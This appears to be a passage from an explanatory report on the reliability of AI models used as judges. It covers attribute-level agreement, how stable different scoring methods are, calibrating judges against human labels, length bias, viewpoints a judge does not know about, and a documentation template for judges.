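Judges agree more about specific qualities than about which answer is better overall. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 21 models compare 50,013 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity and specificity. When two judges chose different overall winners, they still agreed on individual attributes 85.9% of the time. For example, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two answers about exercising at home, yet all 19 rated the same answer more specific. The 85.9% excludes two judges that were strongly affected by the order of the answers,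 as well as comparisons where a judge's choice changed when the order changed. Agreement was much lower on factual accuracy, at 64.2%.

Breaking a score into parts doesn't always make it more stable. Zheng and colleagues tried several methods with Gemini on the good and middling travel plans. These are the variances across variants with the same content:

| Scoring method | Two travellers | Eight travellers |
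|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 0.45 | 1.57 |
| Rubric with fixed weights | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Yes-or-no checklist | 1.10 | 2.22 |
| Score for each traveller, weights chosen by the judge | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Score for each traveller, equal weights | 0.60 | 0.72 |

The checklist was the least stable method, probably because a borderline item flips between no credit and full credit. Giving one overall score was the most stable method for two travellers but did badly for eight. Scoring each traveller separately and combining the scores with equal weights worked best for large groups. An evaluator could score answers separately for engineers, policymakers and executives in the same way, but would have to decide how much each audience counts, and that decision could be wrong even though fixed weights make it visible.

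Human ratings can help set the weights. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's verdicts on the attributes but used reference labels to learn how much each attribute should count. Average agreement with the labels rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved. A few hundred labels from each dataset were enough to get much of the gain. However, some of the labels came from AI systems or benchmark criteria, so the improvement doesn't only reflect closer agreement with people.

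Calibration also reproduces the preferences of whoever supplied the labels. The reference labels favoured wordier answers in one dataset and less wordy ones in another, so weights learned from one group of readers could be wrong for another group. Calibration also can't recover information that the judge failed to extract. If the judge didn't detect that an answer omitted the calm spells, reweighting its other verdicts won't reveal the omission.

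### Length and unknown viewpoints

Longer answers tended to score better on DebateQA. An evaluator can set a word limit or apply a statistical correction that compares scores at equal length. But if a model's answers are longer because they cover more perspectives, the correction may remove credit for that coverage.

None of these remedies supplies a viewpoint that the judge doesn't know. Suppose the skippers' main objection is that the cable to shore would cross the only sheltered anchorage, and nobody has written about it online. A judge without a reference list won't notice when an answer leaves this objection out. Asking narrower questions won't help, because nobody will write one about the anchorage. A panel of judges probably won't know about it either, because models learn from much the same texts. Calibration helps only if the raters know about the anchorage and the evaluator asks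 them what is missing. Planted deletions don't test for it either, since an evaluator can only delete a viewpoint that someone thought to include.

The evaluator can measure part of the gap by taking good answers, removing viewpoints that local people have supplied, and asking the judge what is missing without showing it the list. If the judge names the household bills but never the anchorage, it can't be trusted to assess breadth by itself. It may still be able to check whether each viewpoint appears when given the complete list.

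### What to report about the judge

*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) is a template for documenting a model judge, with 45 questions on five cards. One card covers the context, including the intended audience and the background of the people running the evaluation. Another covers how the evaluators chose and validated the criteria, what the criteria miss, and whose values they reflect. For the power station, the evaluators might write on this second card that the list came from public comments and contains little from people who rent their homes.

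According to the remaining cards, which are more technical, evaluators should report the judge's exact version, its settings, the full prompt, the date they used it and how they calculated the final score. They should also report which other judges and prompts they tried, because trying twenty prompts and publishing only the best one exaggerates how well the judge works. The cards also recommend a small trial with difficult cases, results broken down instead of only averaged, and a statement of the harm a wrong result could cause. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* adds that a report should include how biased the judge was under simple changes to the input and how correlated its repeated judgements were.

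Chehbouni and colleagues drew the questions from earlier research on measurement and evaluation. Completing the cards doesn't make a judge reliable, but it gives readers what they need to assess it. A short version for the town, with invented figures, might read:

> Average coverage was 0.67 on a list of six viewpoints. Twelve residents reviewed the list, but no skippers did. Judge J, version 2, scored the answers on 3 March with the published prompt. The judge matched human raters on 86% of 200 decisions about whether a viewpoint was present (kappa 0.72). It detected 17 of 20 deleted viewpoints and wrongly reported a missing viewpoint in 2 of 20 complete answers. Rewording an answer typically moved its score by 0.05.
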